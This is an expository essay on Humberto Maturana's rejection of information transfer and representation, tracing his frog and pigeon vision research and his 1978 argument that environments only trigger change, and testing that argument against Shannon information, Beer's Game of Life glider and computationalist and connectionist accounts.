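# Humberto Maturana's rejection of information transfer and representation in cognition

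## The view Maturana opposed and the experiments that led him away from it

Humberto Maturana (1928–2021) was a Chilean biologist who argued that living things do not take in information from their surroundings or work with internal pictures of the world. Most sciences of mind assume that animals, at least, do both. Maturana studied frogs, and the two views differ in how they describe a frog catching a fly. In the usual description, light from the fly carries information into the frog's eye, nerve impulses carry it to the brain, and the brain uses it to direct the strike. In Maturana's description, the light only triggers a change in the frog, and the frog's own structure at that moment determines what the change will be. Both sides accept that the light, the impulses and the strike occur, but they disagree about whether "information about the fly" is part of the process or only something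 an observer adds when describing it.

Maturana came to reject information transfer and representation late, after he had helped write one of the best-known papers that took the opposing view. He began as a medical student in Santiago and left in 1954 to study biology in England and the United States. He worked in London under the anatomist J. Z. Young, then took a doctorate at Harvard with an electron-microscope study of the optic nerve in frogs and toads. Through that study he came to Jerome Lettvin's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By 1960 he was back at the University of Chile, where he taught biology to medical students and researched vision in birds.

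In his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), a book he wrote with his former student Francisco Varela, Maturana recalls that his teaching and his research raised questions that seemed to lead in opposite directions. His students wanted to know what had begun when life began and had stayed the same ever since, and he found that he could not tell them. His research made him ask what happens in perception. In 1968 he went to the laboratory of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster at the University of Illinois. The history *Cybernetics in Chile* credits their friendship with a fundamental change in systems science. Von Foerster invited him to a symposium in Chicago to report on the state of the art in the neurophysiology of cognition. Maturana decided to leave out neuronal circuits, impulses and synapses, and to ask what takes place in an organism when it knows something. The talk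 grew into the essay that founded his theory.

### The account he questioned

In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana (1970) briefly describes the view he is abandoning. Because organisms fit their environments, biologists say that an organism's make-up represents its environment and that evolution has stored information about that environment in the nervous system. They also say that the sense organs gather information and that learning encodes it. For this last claim, Maturana cites Young, his former teacher.

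On this account, the world outside the animal is the way it is whether or not the animal looks. When the animal perceives an object, light from the object reaches the receptors, which turn it into nervous activity. Because that activity varies with the object, it carries information about the object. Later stages of the nervous system extract the relevant information and use it to compute a suitable movement. The account is attractive because a frog's strike has to land where the fly is, and the easiest explanation is that something inside the frog varies with the fly's position and steers the strike.

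Two families of theory have developed around this idea. Computationalism is the view that cognition is computation, which in the classical version means using rules to manipulate symbols that represent the world. Connectionism is the view that cognition arises in networks of simple units whose connection strengths change with experience.

In 1970 Maturana began by objecting that the standard account left two questions unanswered, not by calling it false. He asked what it means to "gather information" and what exactly is in the code. These questions were surprising from him because in 1959 he had co-written "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", whose title describes one organ as telling another something.

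### What the frog's eye tells the frog's brain

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts challenged an older assumption that the eye sends the brain a kind of point-by-point copy of the light falling on it. Computationalism and connectionism both descend in part from McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model of nerve cells as logical switches.

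The frog's anatomy already gave reason to doubt the copy theory. Each eye has about a million receptor cells but only half a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve, and each ganglion cell is linked to many thousands of receptors. Earlier physiologists had tested these cells with small spots of light. The four researchers suspected that spots were the wrong stimulus, so they decided to show the frog things it would want to eat, things it would flee, and various shapes, still and moving.

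Lettvin and colleagues opened a small flap of bone, either behind the frog's eye or over the tectum, the part of the midbrain where the optic fibres end. They laid the frog on a cork platform, covered it with a moist cloth to keep it still, and used a fine metal electrode to pick up the impulses of single fibres. An aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, matte grey on the inside, faced the eye. Small magnets held the test objects to its inner surface, and the experimenters moved the objects with a large magnet on the outside. They summarized their method as looking for the stimulus that caused the most activity in each fibre, and then for the aspect of it that mattered, meaning that changes in everything else made little difference.

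Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups.

| Group | What makes the fibre fire | Width of the area it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than its background, that enters the area and may then stay still | about 2° |
| Net convexity | A small dark object with a curved or cornered outline, above all one that moves against its background | larger, for example 7° |
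| Moving edge | Any visible edge, but only while it moves | about 12° |
| Net dimming | A fall in the light, strongest at the centre of the area | about 15° |

A few other fibres measured how dark it was over a wide area. Some fibres were intermediate between the first two groups. All four groups worked much the same despite large changes in overall brightness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the nerve transmits light intensities.

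The convexity fibres impressed Lettvin and colleagues most. When they moved a dark square 8° wide through such a fibre's 7° receptive field, it fired if a corner led but not if a straight edge did. They waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye and got no response. Moving a fly-sized object across the photograph produced an excellent response, which vanished when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. A tenth of a second of darkness also ended the response to an object at rest. The researchers admitted they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

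"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" concluded that the eye speaks to the brain "in a language already highly organized and interpreted". It compared the eye to a man who watches clouds and reports them to a weather station. Only light reaches him, but his reports are about clouds, so anyone who tried to learn his vocabulary by flashing lamps at him would fail. The analogy still has a sender, a code and a receiver, as in the standard account, but the eye interprets what it sees before reporting it.

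In hindsight, two other remarks in the paper point away from the idea that the eye simply reports to the brain. The first is that each spot in the visual field reaches the tectum already set in a context of edges, curves, movement and dimming. The researchers held that these contexts are inherited, and called them the "physiological synthetic *a priori*", after Kant's term for knowledge that does not come from experience yet applies to everything we can experience. The second concerns fibres that carry activity from the tectum back to the retina. The researchers had recorded from these fibres and thought that they noticeably altered the sensitivity of the ganglion cells, which would mean that the brain continually adjusts the eye.

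The frog study refutes the copy theory and shows that the retina's structure determines which features of a scene affect the rest of the nervous system, but it isn't evidence against information transfer. A device that discards most of its input and passes on a little is still a channel. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information as the drop in uncertainty about one thing that comes from knowing another. By that measure a convexity fibre carries information about small moving objects, because anyone who hears it fire can be more confident that one is present. The information is coarse (a frog will also leap at a bit of dangled meat), but a selective processor would be expected to deliver coarse information. Maturana interpreted the study in much the same way at the time. In his later introduction he says that he and Lettvin had assumed there was an objective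 reality outside the animal, which the animal perceives and obtains information about to compute its behaviour, and that this assumption showed in their talk of "feature detectors".

### From wavelengths to reports of colour

In 1961 Maturana and Samy Frenk began studying the pigeon, still working from the old assumption, and easily sorted its retinal ganglion cells into classes. They ran into trouble in 1964, when Gabriela Uribe joined them and they began studying colour vision.

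If colour vision mapped a coloured world onto the nervous system, each mixture of wavelengths should correspond to a particular pattern of nervous activity and a particular colour. Maturana and his two collaborators could not find this correspondence. Lights of quite different composition, in simple and complicated arrangements, can produce colour experiences that a person cannot tell apart. The cells were of the types other physiologists had described, excited by one part of the spectrum and inhibited by another. But the geometry of the object affected their responses, even though the layout of their receptive fields bore no relation to that geometry. It seemed to Maturana that the nervous system used geometric relations to distinguish colours.

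Wavelength could vary while the colour stayed the same, so it was a bad guide to which retinal activity goes with a colour. Maturana and his colleagues instead tried to correlate retinal activity with the subject's reported experience of colour, which stayed constant. This required them to describe the activity of the ganglion cells without reference to the stimulus, and to "close" the nervous system by treating a report of colour as if it stood for the state of the system as a whole. By Maturana's account, the approach allowed them to generate the observer's entire colour space. They published it in 1968 in what he calls "a very unknown article", *A Biological Theory of Relativistic Colour Coding in the Primate Retina*. The title still used the word "coding", and two years later he asked what that word meant.

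Maturana concluded that the outside world only triggers activity that the nervous system itself determines, and that perception specifies an external reality rather than grasping one. He reasoned that the nervous system is a closed network, in which activity leads only to more activity, and so cannot distinguish perception from hallucination. He and Varela later made the same point about colour, in a line reprinted by The Marginalian (2026), writing that the experience corresponds to a pattern of nervous activity "which its structure determines". After reaching this conclusion, Maturana asked how an organism comes to have a structure that lets it operate adequately where it lives, instead of how it obtains information about its environment.

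This goes well beyond what the colour work can support. The work does show that the wavelengths arriving from a point do not determine the colour seen there, and that explaining colour experience requires looking at relations within the visual system. But the closure of the nervous system was a working assumption of the study. If the assumption led to a good model of colour space, that is a reason to think it useful, but it does not show that the rival assumption would have failed. Information can also get through when many different lights produce the same colour. Countless arrangements of air molecules produce a thermometer reading of 20 degrees, and the reading is still informative about the room.

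Within ten years, a rival theory of colour appeared in Edwin Land's *The Retinex Theory of Color Vision* (1977). Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, started from the same gap between light and colour but kept the vocabulary of codes that Maturana had dropped. He proposed that the retina and cortex may treat a colour as a code for a three-part report from the retina. The code does not depend on the amount of light arriving, but it correlates with the reflectance of objects, which is the share of light their surfaces send back. If Land was right, Maturana had shown that colour does not correspond to wavelength, but had concluded too quickly that it corresponds to no external variable.

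The claim about hallucination also needs a qualification, which Maturana supplied in 1970. He wrote that nervous activity that starts inside is indistinguishable from activity that starts outside unless accompanying events, the location of the activity or the consequences of further interactions reveal its origin. This is a large exception for an animal that can move its head and look again.

Maturana did not soften his position with age. In the introduction to *From Being to Doing* (Maturana and Poerksen, 2004), he writes that "nothing external to us can tell us anything about itself". This comes close to retracting the title of the 1959 paper he co-wrote, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain".

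### A vocabulary for the new question

Maturana thought that he would keep returning to the old view if he used its terms, so he coined his own, and the rest of his argument depends on them. A geranium on a windowsill is enough to explain them.

The plant's *structure* is what it consists of at this moment, including its cells, its leaves and the amount of water in its stem, and the actual relations between these components. Its *organization* is the smaller set of relations that must stay constant for it to remain a living plant. Pinching off a leaf changes the structure but preserves the organization, whereas burning the plant destroys the organization and leaves ash, which is a different kind of thing. Maturana (1978) makes this distinction in *Cognition*; he had used both words more loosely in his earlier writings.

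Maturana believed he could say what the organization of living things is. The geranium's cells produce the molecules they are made of, including those of the membranes that enclose them, and these molecules keep the production going. The flowerpot also has a structure and an organization, but it does not produce its own material. Maturana called this continuous self-production *autopoiesis*. He invented the word while a friend, José Bulnes, was telling him about an essay on Don Quixote's choice between *praxis*, the path of arms, and *poiesis*, the path of letters.

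The plant's *medium* is whatever it can interact with, such as light, water, soil and the draught from the window. A price sticker on the pot is not part of the medium, although a person in the room sees it as part of the plant's surroundings. That person is the *observer*, someone who distinguishes a system from its surroundings and describes how the two relate. The observer sees both the window and the bending stem, and may say that the geranium knows where the light is. The stem itself contains only cells, which grow at different rates because of how they are built and what the light has triggered in them.

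The 1959 comparison of the frog's eye to a cloud-watcher reporting in code already relied on an observer who could see both the signals and what they referred to. Lettvin and colleagues remarked that the watcher's code is easy to crack if one can also see his portion of the sky. The experimenters were in that position because they could see both the fly-sized object and the electrode trace, whereas the frog's brain has only the impulses. For Maturana, this means that the "information about the fly" belongs to the experimenters' description and not to anything that happens in the frog. A defender of the standard account will answer that the brain doesn't need separate access to the fly, as long as the impulses vary reliably with it and the frog eats because they do.

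## Why Maturana says the environment triggers and never instructs

Maturana accepted that a fly affects a frog, as it must if the frog's nerve impulses vary with the fly. But he denied that the fly, or anything else outside the frog, determines what that effect will be. By 1978 he had an argument for this that did not depend on frogs, pigeons or nervous systems, and he meant it to apply to everything science can study.

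### The argument of 1978

Maturana (1978), in *Biology of Language*, packed the argument into little more than a page. Step by step, it runs as follows.

1. In a structure-determined system, the system's own structure fixes every change. An outside agent can set a change off, but the agent's properties do not specify what the change will be.
2. An encounter with such a system either perturbs it, changing its structure while its organization survives, or destroys it, so that the organization is lost. The agent is only a trigger in both cases. The system's structure even settles which agents can affect it at all.
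3. An instructive interaction would be an encounter in which the properties of the outside agent specified the state that the system takes on.
4. If systems were instructable, they would all take on the same state under the same perturbation, and an observer could not tell them apart.
5. Observers do tell systems apart, because systems respond differently to what look like identical perturbations. Those systems are therefore not instructable.
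6. Scientists explain a system's changes by the relations and interactions of its components. They can therefore deal only with structure-determined systems, which do not undergo instructive interactions.
7. To describe an encounter as an instruction, or as a transfer of information, is "at best, metaphorical".

The geranium on the windowsill illustrates the first two steps. A cool draught slows its growth and a hard frost kills it, but the same frost leaves a spruce unharmed, so the cold alone does not determine the outcome. Maturana illustrated the sixth step with King Midas, whose touch turned everything to gold. A scientist who studied instructable systems would be in Midas's position, because the instruments would determine whatever the scientist found.

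Step 4 is the weak step. Two radio-controlled clocks of different makes will show the same time after receiving the same signal, even though they differ in other respects. The step therefore shows only that outside agents do not specify *everything* about a system, and few people have ever claimed that they do. Maturana could answer, correctly, that the clocks respond to the signal only because they contain receivers built to do so. But this answer sets a very strict standard for "specify". If an agent specifies a change only when the structure of the affected thing contributes nothing, then it follows from the definition, without any experiment, that no encounter is instructive.

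Step 6 also commits Maturana to a view of chance. He accepted chance in science only as a way to model systems that nobody can observe in detail. A physicist who thinks radioactive decay is truly random will reject this view. The rest of the argument could still hold if structure fixed the odds of each outcome instead of the outcome itself.

### Structural coupling

If nothing outside an organism instructs it, its fit with its surroundings needs another explanation. Maturana called both this fit and the process that produces it structural coupling.

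At any moment, an organism's structure determines which changes it could undergo and which encounters could trigger them. Which of those encounters happen depends on the medium, which changes in its own way. Each encounter slightly alters the organism's structure, and with it the range of possible changes and triggers. Over a lifetime, the sequence of encounters selects one path among the many that the organism's structure allowed. Some paths end in disintegration, so any organism still alive has a structure that works where it lives. If the medium is plastic too, as when it includes another animal, the organism and the medium select changes in each other.

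Maturana gave two examples from within a single lifetime. The body already has cells that can make many different antibodies. When a foreign substance, or antigen, enters the body, it triggers some of these cells to multiply but does not shape the antibodies that will bind to it. The body also constantly renews bone in thin layers, which it lays down without regard to stress. It then preferentially reabsorbs the layers that bear no load, so the remaining ones follow the lines of stress.

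The antibody example also shows a limit of his argument. Immunologists once took instruction literally. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that an antigen acts as a mould around which the antibody folds. Biologists were able to test that theory, so it was within the reach of science, and they gave it up because the evidence went against it. Maturana would have had to add that a moulded antibody, too, folds only in ways that its own flexible chain permits. By his definition, then, even Pauling's mould is only a trigger, and his 1978 argument cannot help anyone decide between moulding and selection.

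### Three machines and one bit

A machine with two states, 0 and 1, is enough to test the last step of the argument, from "no instruction" to "no information transfer". Before each move, a coin toss sets the machine's input to 0 or 1. Machine A moves to the state that matches the input, and machine C moves to the opposite state. Machine B applies exclusive OR (XOR) to the input and its current state, so it moves to 1 if the two differ and to 0 if they agree.

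| Current state | Input | A's next state | C's next state | B's next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and C behave as Maturana requires. An input of 1 sends A to 1 and C to 0, so the input alone does not specify the result, and an observer can tell the two machines apart by their responses.

Shannon information instead measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the next state. Before the toss, each machine's next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the uncertainty is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. For A and C, learning the input removes all of that uncertainty, so the information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The measure is symmetrical, so the next state also carries 1 bit about the input.

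In B, suppose the current state is random and nobody has looked at it. An input of 0 leaves the state alone and an input of 1 flips it, but either way the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Someone who knows the current state can work out the next one from the input, so for them the information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

All three machines are structure-determined, and none undergoes an instructive interaction in Maturana's sense. Yet in A and C the next state carries all the information there is about the input. His argument rules out complete specification from outside, but it allows the input and the structure to determine the result together, which is all a theory of information transfer needs. Ordinary usage is similar, since saying that a letter informed someone doesn't imply that it would have the same effect on every recipient.

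The machines do support a narrower claim of Maturana's. A and C receive the same bit and respond in opposite ways, so the amount of information in a signal does not determine what the receiver will do. Even in these machines, a signal does not have a built-in meaning that fixes how every receiver responds.

Machine B supports Maturana's view better, because even within information theory it is questionable to call what happens there "transfer". Schreiber's *Measuring Information Transfer* introduced a widely used measure called transfer entropy, which is how much a source improves the prediction of a system's next state when the system's past is already known. By that measure, B receives a full bit at every step. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) objected to this interpretation in *Information Flows?*, using the same machine as their first example. Neither the input nor B's own past predicts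 anything about B's next state alone, but together they provide the whole bit. James and colleagues concluded that the bit belongs to the two jointly, and that calling it a flow from the input is a mistake. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) counts 0 bits of "intrinsic" flow and 1 bit of "synergistic" flow for a pair of this type. But James and colleagues still allowed the word "flow" where the source's past is solely responsible for the information, and machine A meets that condition.

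Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, turned the contrast between A and B into a matter of degree. Their model machine copies its input whenever its own state is 0. When its state is 1, it inverts the input with probability *d* and copies it otherwise. With *d* at 0 the model is machine A and all the transfer is independent of the machine's state, while with *d* at 1 it is machine B and all the transfer depends on the state. Williams and Beer tied the difference to control. An operator who wants A in state 1 can just send a 1, which is instruction in any ordinary sense of the word. An operator who wants B in state 1 must first find out which state it is in.

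In organisms, the effect of an input may often depend on the present state of the system receiving it. Williams and Beer applied their measures to recordings from a patient with sleep apnoea and found that the state-independent transfer between heart rate and breathing was consistent with zero in both directions. The heart influenced breathing most when chest volume was low, less when it was high, and least when it was near the average. Maturana insisted on this kind of dependence on present structure, but Williams and Beer found it by measuring information transfer.

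### Whether the information belongs to the observer

Maturana's best reply is that the correlation belongs to an observer who can see both the coin and the machine, as it did with the frog and the fly. Whitaker (2003), in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, quotes a 1975 passage in which Maturana calls information "an expression of the cognitive uncertainty of the observer" and denies that it is a component at work in the system. Machine B seems to support him, since its figure rises from 0 bits to 1 when somebody looks at the current state, although nothing in the machine has changed.

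The two figures, however, measure different things. One measures how well the input alone predicts the next state, and the other measures how well the input and the current state together predict it. An observer chooses which to calculate, but the machine and the coin determine both values, and they would produce the same frequencies if no one were observing them.

The machine can also use the correlation without an observer. Suppose B has a second cell that compares B's old state with its new one and takes the value 1 whenever they differ. Since B flips exactly when the input is 1, this cell will match the input at every step, without any direct contact with the coin. It could then switch on a motor or close a valve. Other parts of the machine can therefore use the dependence, though whether the cell *represents* the input is a separate question.

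Maturana's vocabulary also depends on an observer. In *Biology of Language* he writes that the inside and outside of a closed system exist only for the person who observes it. A trigger is something outside that sets off a change inside, so triggers belong to the observer's description as much as information does. He is right that a bit is not a part of the machine in the way a switch may be. He would also be right to scorn a theory in which information travelled into the frog like a fluid, but Shannon's theory does not treat information that way.

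Structural coupling even depends on the kind of correlation Maturana set aside. He describes its result as an "effective spatiotemporal correspondence" between changes in the organism and recurrent changes in the medium. If the two sets of changes correspond, knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and that is Shannon information. The word "select" also implies Shannon information, because Shannon measured information by the range of possibilities from which a message is selected. If an animal's structure allows eight equally likely changes and events in the medium select one, those events supply log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

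Maturana says the medium can never specify a system's structure, yet at one point he describes learned behaviour as the work of a nervous system whose structure has been "specified (selected) through experience". The parenthesis suggests that he noticed the slip and meant only selection, but a long enough series of selections can narrow a structure down as tightly as any specification.

### The glider, an exact model of triggering

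Randall Beer, the cognitive scientist who worked with Williams on information transfer, has also studied the glider, a small pattern in the Game of Life that is so simple he could list everything that might ever happen to it. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, an off cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, an on cell with two or three neighbours on stays on, and every other cell is off. In an otherwise empty grid, a glider reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. Beer treats it as a minimal case of autopoiesis because its cells keep regenerating the arrangement that regenerates them. The glider alternates between two forms, a wedge and a rocket, and has 16 possible states when all their rotations and mirror images are counted.

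Twenty-four cells immediately surround the glider, so it can have 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, different surroundings. Beer computed how each one affects each of the glider's forms.

| Form of the glider | Surroundings it survives | Share of surroundings that destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 72,440 | 99.57% |
| Rocket | 22,496 | 99.87% |

Both forms survive 1,148 of these surroundings, and 16,683,428 destroy the glider whichever form it is in. The survivable surroundings fall into six classes according to the change that follows, and differences within a class don't affect what the glider does next. One class turns a wedge in a new direction but destroys any rocket. The glider's present structure therefore helps determine what an encounter does, including whether it perturbs the glider or destroys it, as Maturana held. But the surroundings help determine this too. Beer writes the next state as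 a function of both the present state and the class of perturbation, as in machine B.

Beer also used the model to measure selection by the medium. If an experimenter can choose any survivable class of surroundings at each step, a given wedge can go through 208 different five-step histories. When Beer set the surroundings only once, in an otherwise empty grid, and then let the rules of the game run, only five of those histories remained. Of the 72,440 surroundings that the wedge survives for one step, it survives 4,458 for two steps, 2,362 for five and 2,241 for more than ten. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer later worked out every possible life of a glider in sufficiently small grids, where the glider and its environment constrain each other.

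The line between perturbing and destroying a glider is less absolute than these counts suggest. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derived the glider's possible transitions from its organization, without testing surroundings one by one. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organization at all. They concede that an observer would draw the line elsewhere if they counted a glider as surviving a brief disruption when it re-formed at once.

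Beer also used Shannon's measure to calculate how much information a glider's state gives about the perturbations it has met. When he imposed sequences of perturbations from outside, the information was complete at first but declined from the third step, as different histories began to lead to the same state. When he let the surroundings evolve by the game's own rules, the histories never merged, and the glider's state always gave perfect information about the classes of perturbation it had met. He did not expect this to hold for environments in general, and in these runs the surroundings stopped affecting the glider after the second step. But although the environment could only trigger changes in this glider, an onlooker who knew its starting state could work out from its present state exactly which classes of perturbation it had met.

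## Representation in Maturana's, computationalist and connectionist accounts

A representation is an internal state that stands for something else and guides behaviour because it stands for that thing. An observer can infer from a narrow ring in a tree trunk that one summer was dry, much as Beer could infer a glider's past from its present state. But the tree does not use the ring as a record, so few people would say that the ring represents the summer to the tree. Computationalists and most connectionists hold that brains contain representations. Maturana denied this and held that people who think they have found one have mistaken their own description of an animal for a part of the animal.

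### The nervous system as a closed network

Nerve cells act on other nerve cells, so every change of activity in a nervous system leads to further changes of activity in it. In *Biology of Language*, Maturana argues that this is true even of sense organs and muscles. Muscles move the animal, and the movement alters what reaches its sense organs, so the surroundings only link motor cells back to sensory ones. An observer standing in the gap between two nerve cells could call one side an output and the other an input, but the nervous system would not end at that gap. Maturana thought it just as arbitrary to end it at the skin.

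Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, illustrate the idea with a thermostat. If the sensor is in one house and the radiator in another, the system has a clear beginning and end. If both are in the same house, the radiator's heat returns to the sensor through the air, and one could just as well call the radiator the input and the sensor the output. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue the same for animals, saying that an observer can only stipulate, not discover, where a loop of sensing and moving starts.

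Closure in this sense shows that we choose which part of the loop to call the input, but outside events still affect the loop. If someone opens a window, the sensor cools, whichever part we call the input.

Maturana gives the example of a pilot who lands in thick fog. Unable to see outside the cockpit, he works the controls so that the instrument readings follow a certain course. When he climbs out, his wife and friends praise the landing, and he replies in surprise that he did not fly or land anything, but only kept some readings in sequence. The people on the ground can describe a landing because they see both the plane and the runway. Maturana adds that if the same internal sequence unfolded in a medium that did not match the plane, there would be no flight. This is what happens in a flight simulator.

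A critic can use the same example against Maturana. Engineers build an altimeter so that its needle varies with height, and pilots rely on this. A pilot who forgets to set it to the local air pressure can keep every reading where it should be and still hit the ground short of the runway. To explain the crash, an investigator has to say that the needle showed 300 metres when the plane was at 200. Maturana would correctly point out that the investigator is an observer, but why the plane crashed is still a good question, and a list of changes inside the cockpit does not answer it.

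Maturana explained learning without representation. A rat that knows a maze behaves as if it had a map, but in his account its experiences have selected a structure that now produces adequate runs. Someone who observed only the present workings of its nervous system could not tell a learned run from an instinctive one, because the two differ only in how the structure arose. Maturana also held that activity in the closed network of nerve cells could not by itself change the network's structure. Nerve cells change because, like other cells, they are open to chemical and physical influences, and these changes alter which activity can occur later. A teacher's aim gives the process a direction but does not specify the resulting structure, so two pupils who have both learned that 7 × 8 is 56 may have quite different brains.

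Computationalists can accept that last point and even use it to support their view. Hilary Putnam, who first gave the representational theory of mind a computational form, began from the observation that different physical systems can be in the same psychological state.

In 1970 Maturana allowed that an animal's further interactions can distinguish perception from hallucination, but in 1978 he took the stricter position that the two are distinguishable "only in the social domain". This seems too strong. A thirsty animal that runs to a mirage and finds sand will stop trying to drink even when no other animal is present.

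Maturana accepted representation only within language, where people coordinate how they coordinate their behaviour and one thing can stand for another. He denied that it explains how an organism operates. Villalobos (2014), in *The Biological Roots of Cognition and the Social Origins of Mind*, concludes from this that internal representations are "explanatory fictions". He argues that nobody explains rivers or stars by appeal to meanings, and that living things are natural systems of the same metaphysical kind. Computationalists object to this comparison because rivers do not reason.

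### The case for symbols

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out the classical view in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They proposed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Such a system contains physical patterns, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, copy, alter and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. This definition already contains a reply to Maturana, because designation depends on what the system can do, not on how an observer interprets the expression.

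The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the best-known argument for this view, beginning with *The Language of Thought* (1975). Suppose a woman believes that her keys are in her coat or on her desk. She sees that they are not on the desk, so she goes to the coat. Meanings do not physically act on neurons, so it is puzzling that her thoughts follow one another sensibly. Computers show how this can happen. A machine can follow the rule "given *A or B* and *not B*, write *A*" by responding only to the shapes of the symbols, and the result will be true whenever the premises are, whatever A and B mean. If thoughts have parts arranged like those of a sentence, a purely physical process can lead from one thought to the next in a way that fits their meanings.

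Fodor could therefore accept structural determinism in full. He agreed that a state's physical properties determine its effects. But he held that the states also have content, and that psychologists need that content to describe what the woman's various movements have in common.

His case is stronger when the woman is mistaken. If she believes her keys are in her coat but they are in the car, she still walks to the coat, so her belief explains where she goes and the keys' actual location cannot. Maturana classed a mistake as learned behaviour in circumstances that do not fit it. He left it to an observer to notice the misfit, but the woman notices it herself when she finds the pocket empty.

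Some of the disagreement is about what "cognition" means. *The Enactivist Revolution* distinguishes the cognitivist use of the word from its use by writers influenced by Maturana, for whom a cognitive system is any behaving system that maintains itself, including a bacterium. A theory of how bacteria stay alive may well do without symbols, but this tells us little about how people search for keys. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), who reject computationalism, describe it in *From Maps to Metabolism* as a theory of states such as knowledge and belief, which it treats as computational relations to representations with content.

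### Content without symbols

Connectionists accept that cognition uses representations, but not that these take the form of sentences. In a small artificial network, for example, four input cells, each at +1 or −1, connect to one output cell that sets how far a frog shoots its tongue. The output is the sum of each input multiplied by the weight of its connection. All the weights start at 0. A trainer presents a fly at 1 cm and then a fly at 3 cm, each time adding to every weight a quarter of the correct distance multiplied by that connection's input.

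| Connection | Input for a fly at 1 cm | Input for a fly at 3 cm | Weight after both lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Second | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Third | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | −1 | −1 | −1 |

For the near fly the output is now 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1, and for the far fly it is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3. No single weight stands for either fly, and no part of the network contains a rule about distance. Each connection contributes to both outputs, so cutting the first one changes them to 0 and 2.

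David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues made the case for such networks in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). One of their networks learned the past tenses of English verbs and went through a phase of regularizing irregular ones, as children do, although nobody had given it the rule. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Symbols with reusable parts guarantee this, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a connectionist network does not unless it implements such symbols.

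Connectionism is closer to Maturana's account in that it treats learning as changes in structure, and activity depends on the structure at the time. But Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) that it keeps the assumption they most wanted to remove, because connectionists still judge a network by whether its states correspond to features of a world that is already given. This criticism applies to the frog network, whose trainer knows where the flies are and supplies the correct distances.

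As an alternative, Varela and colleagues described Bittorio, a ring of simple cells placed among random 0s and 1s. One version changes its pattern after an odd number of perturbations at the same spot and returns to the original after an even number. An observer may say it recognizes odd sequences, although nobody defined that task for it.

Thompson later classed connectionist networks as systems controlled from outside. Villalobos and Dewhurst assume that he meant networks trained on supplied answers, and they allow that networks trained without such answers may be partly autonomous. A connectionist might reply that the objection doesn't show that even networks trained on supplied answers lack representations, only that a person set their standard of success. Natural selection also sets a standard, since a frog that always reaches 1 cm for flies 3 cm away will starve.

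### Frogs that strike the wrong way

In a 1957 review of his work, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry described operations that caused animals to make systematic errors. He cut a frog's optic nerves where they cross and joined them so that each eye grew connections to the wrong side of the brain. When a fly moved on the frog's left, the frog struck at the corresponding point on its right. In other animals he rotated the eyeball in its socket, and the errors always matched the angle of rotation. After a half-turn, an animal would strike 30 degrees to the right and 10 degrees down at a fly that was 30 degrees to the left and 10 degrees up. Sperry reported that the animals never learned to correct these errors.

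Experiments on touch gave similar results. Nancy Miner, who worked with Sperry, cut a flap of skin from the trunk of a frog larva, rotated it by 180 degrees and let it heal. When she tickled the adult frog on the back, it scratched its belly. Sperry inferred that nerve fibres find their targets by chemical affinity, and that the local quality of the skin determines the connections, regardless of how they affect the animal. Leon Stone and George Szekely rotated the eyes of embryos before the eyes had begun to work, and the animals still grew up with inverted vision. Old habits could not be the cause, because the animals had never learned the normal directions.

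Maturana and Varela retell the rotated-eye experiment in *The Tree of Knowledge*. In their reading, up, down, front and back in the outside world exist for the experimenter but not for the frog. The frog has only an internal correlation between the place on the retina where a disturbance occurs and the muscle contractions that move its body and tongue. The surgery leaves this correlation intact, and it still determines where the tongue goes. This reading predicts the frog's misses without referring to what the frog believes about the fly.

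Sperry described an illusory reversal of the visual field, and Scientific American's *The Eye and the Brain* (1956) reported that a newt with a rotated eye "sees upside down". A representationalist can develop this description. A frog with a rotated eye aims well, but at a place where there is no fly. The same brain state would guide a successful strike if the eye were upright, and frogs have that wiring because it guided their ancestors' tongues to food. On this view, the state therefore wrongly indicates a fly on the right.

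The two readings predict the same strikes, so we cannot use the strikes to choose between them, but they explain different things. The frog's retina, wiring and muscles are enough to explain where its tongue goes, and Maturana is right that the fly's position adds nothing to that explanation. To explain why this frog starves while frogs with normal eyes eat, we need the relation between the wiring and the position of flies. The representationalist also has to say exactly what the frog gets wrong. Frogs leap at dangled meat, so the frog's internal state might mean "fly", "food" or "small moving thing", and we cannot tell which from the misses.

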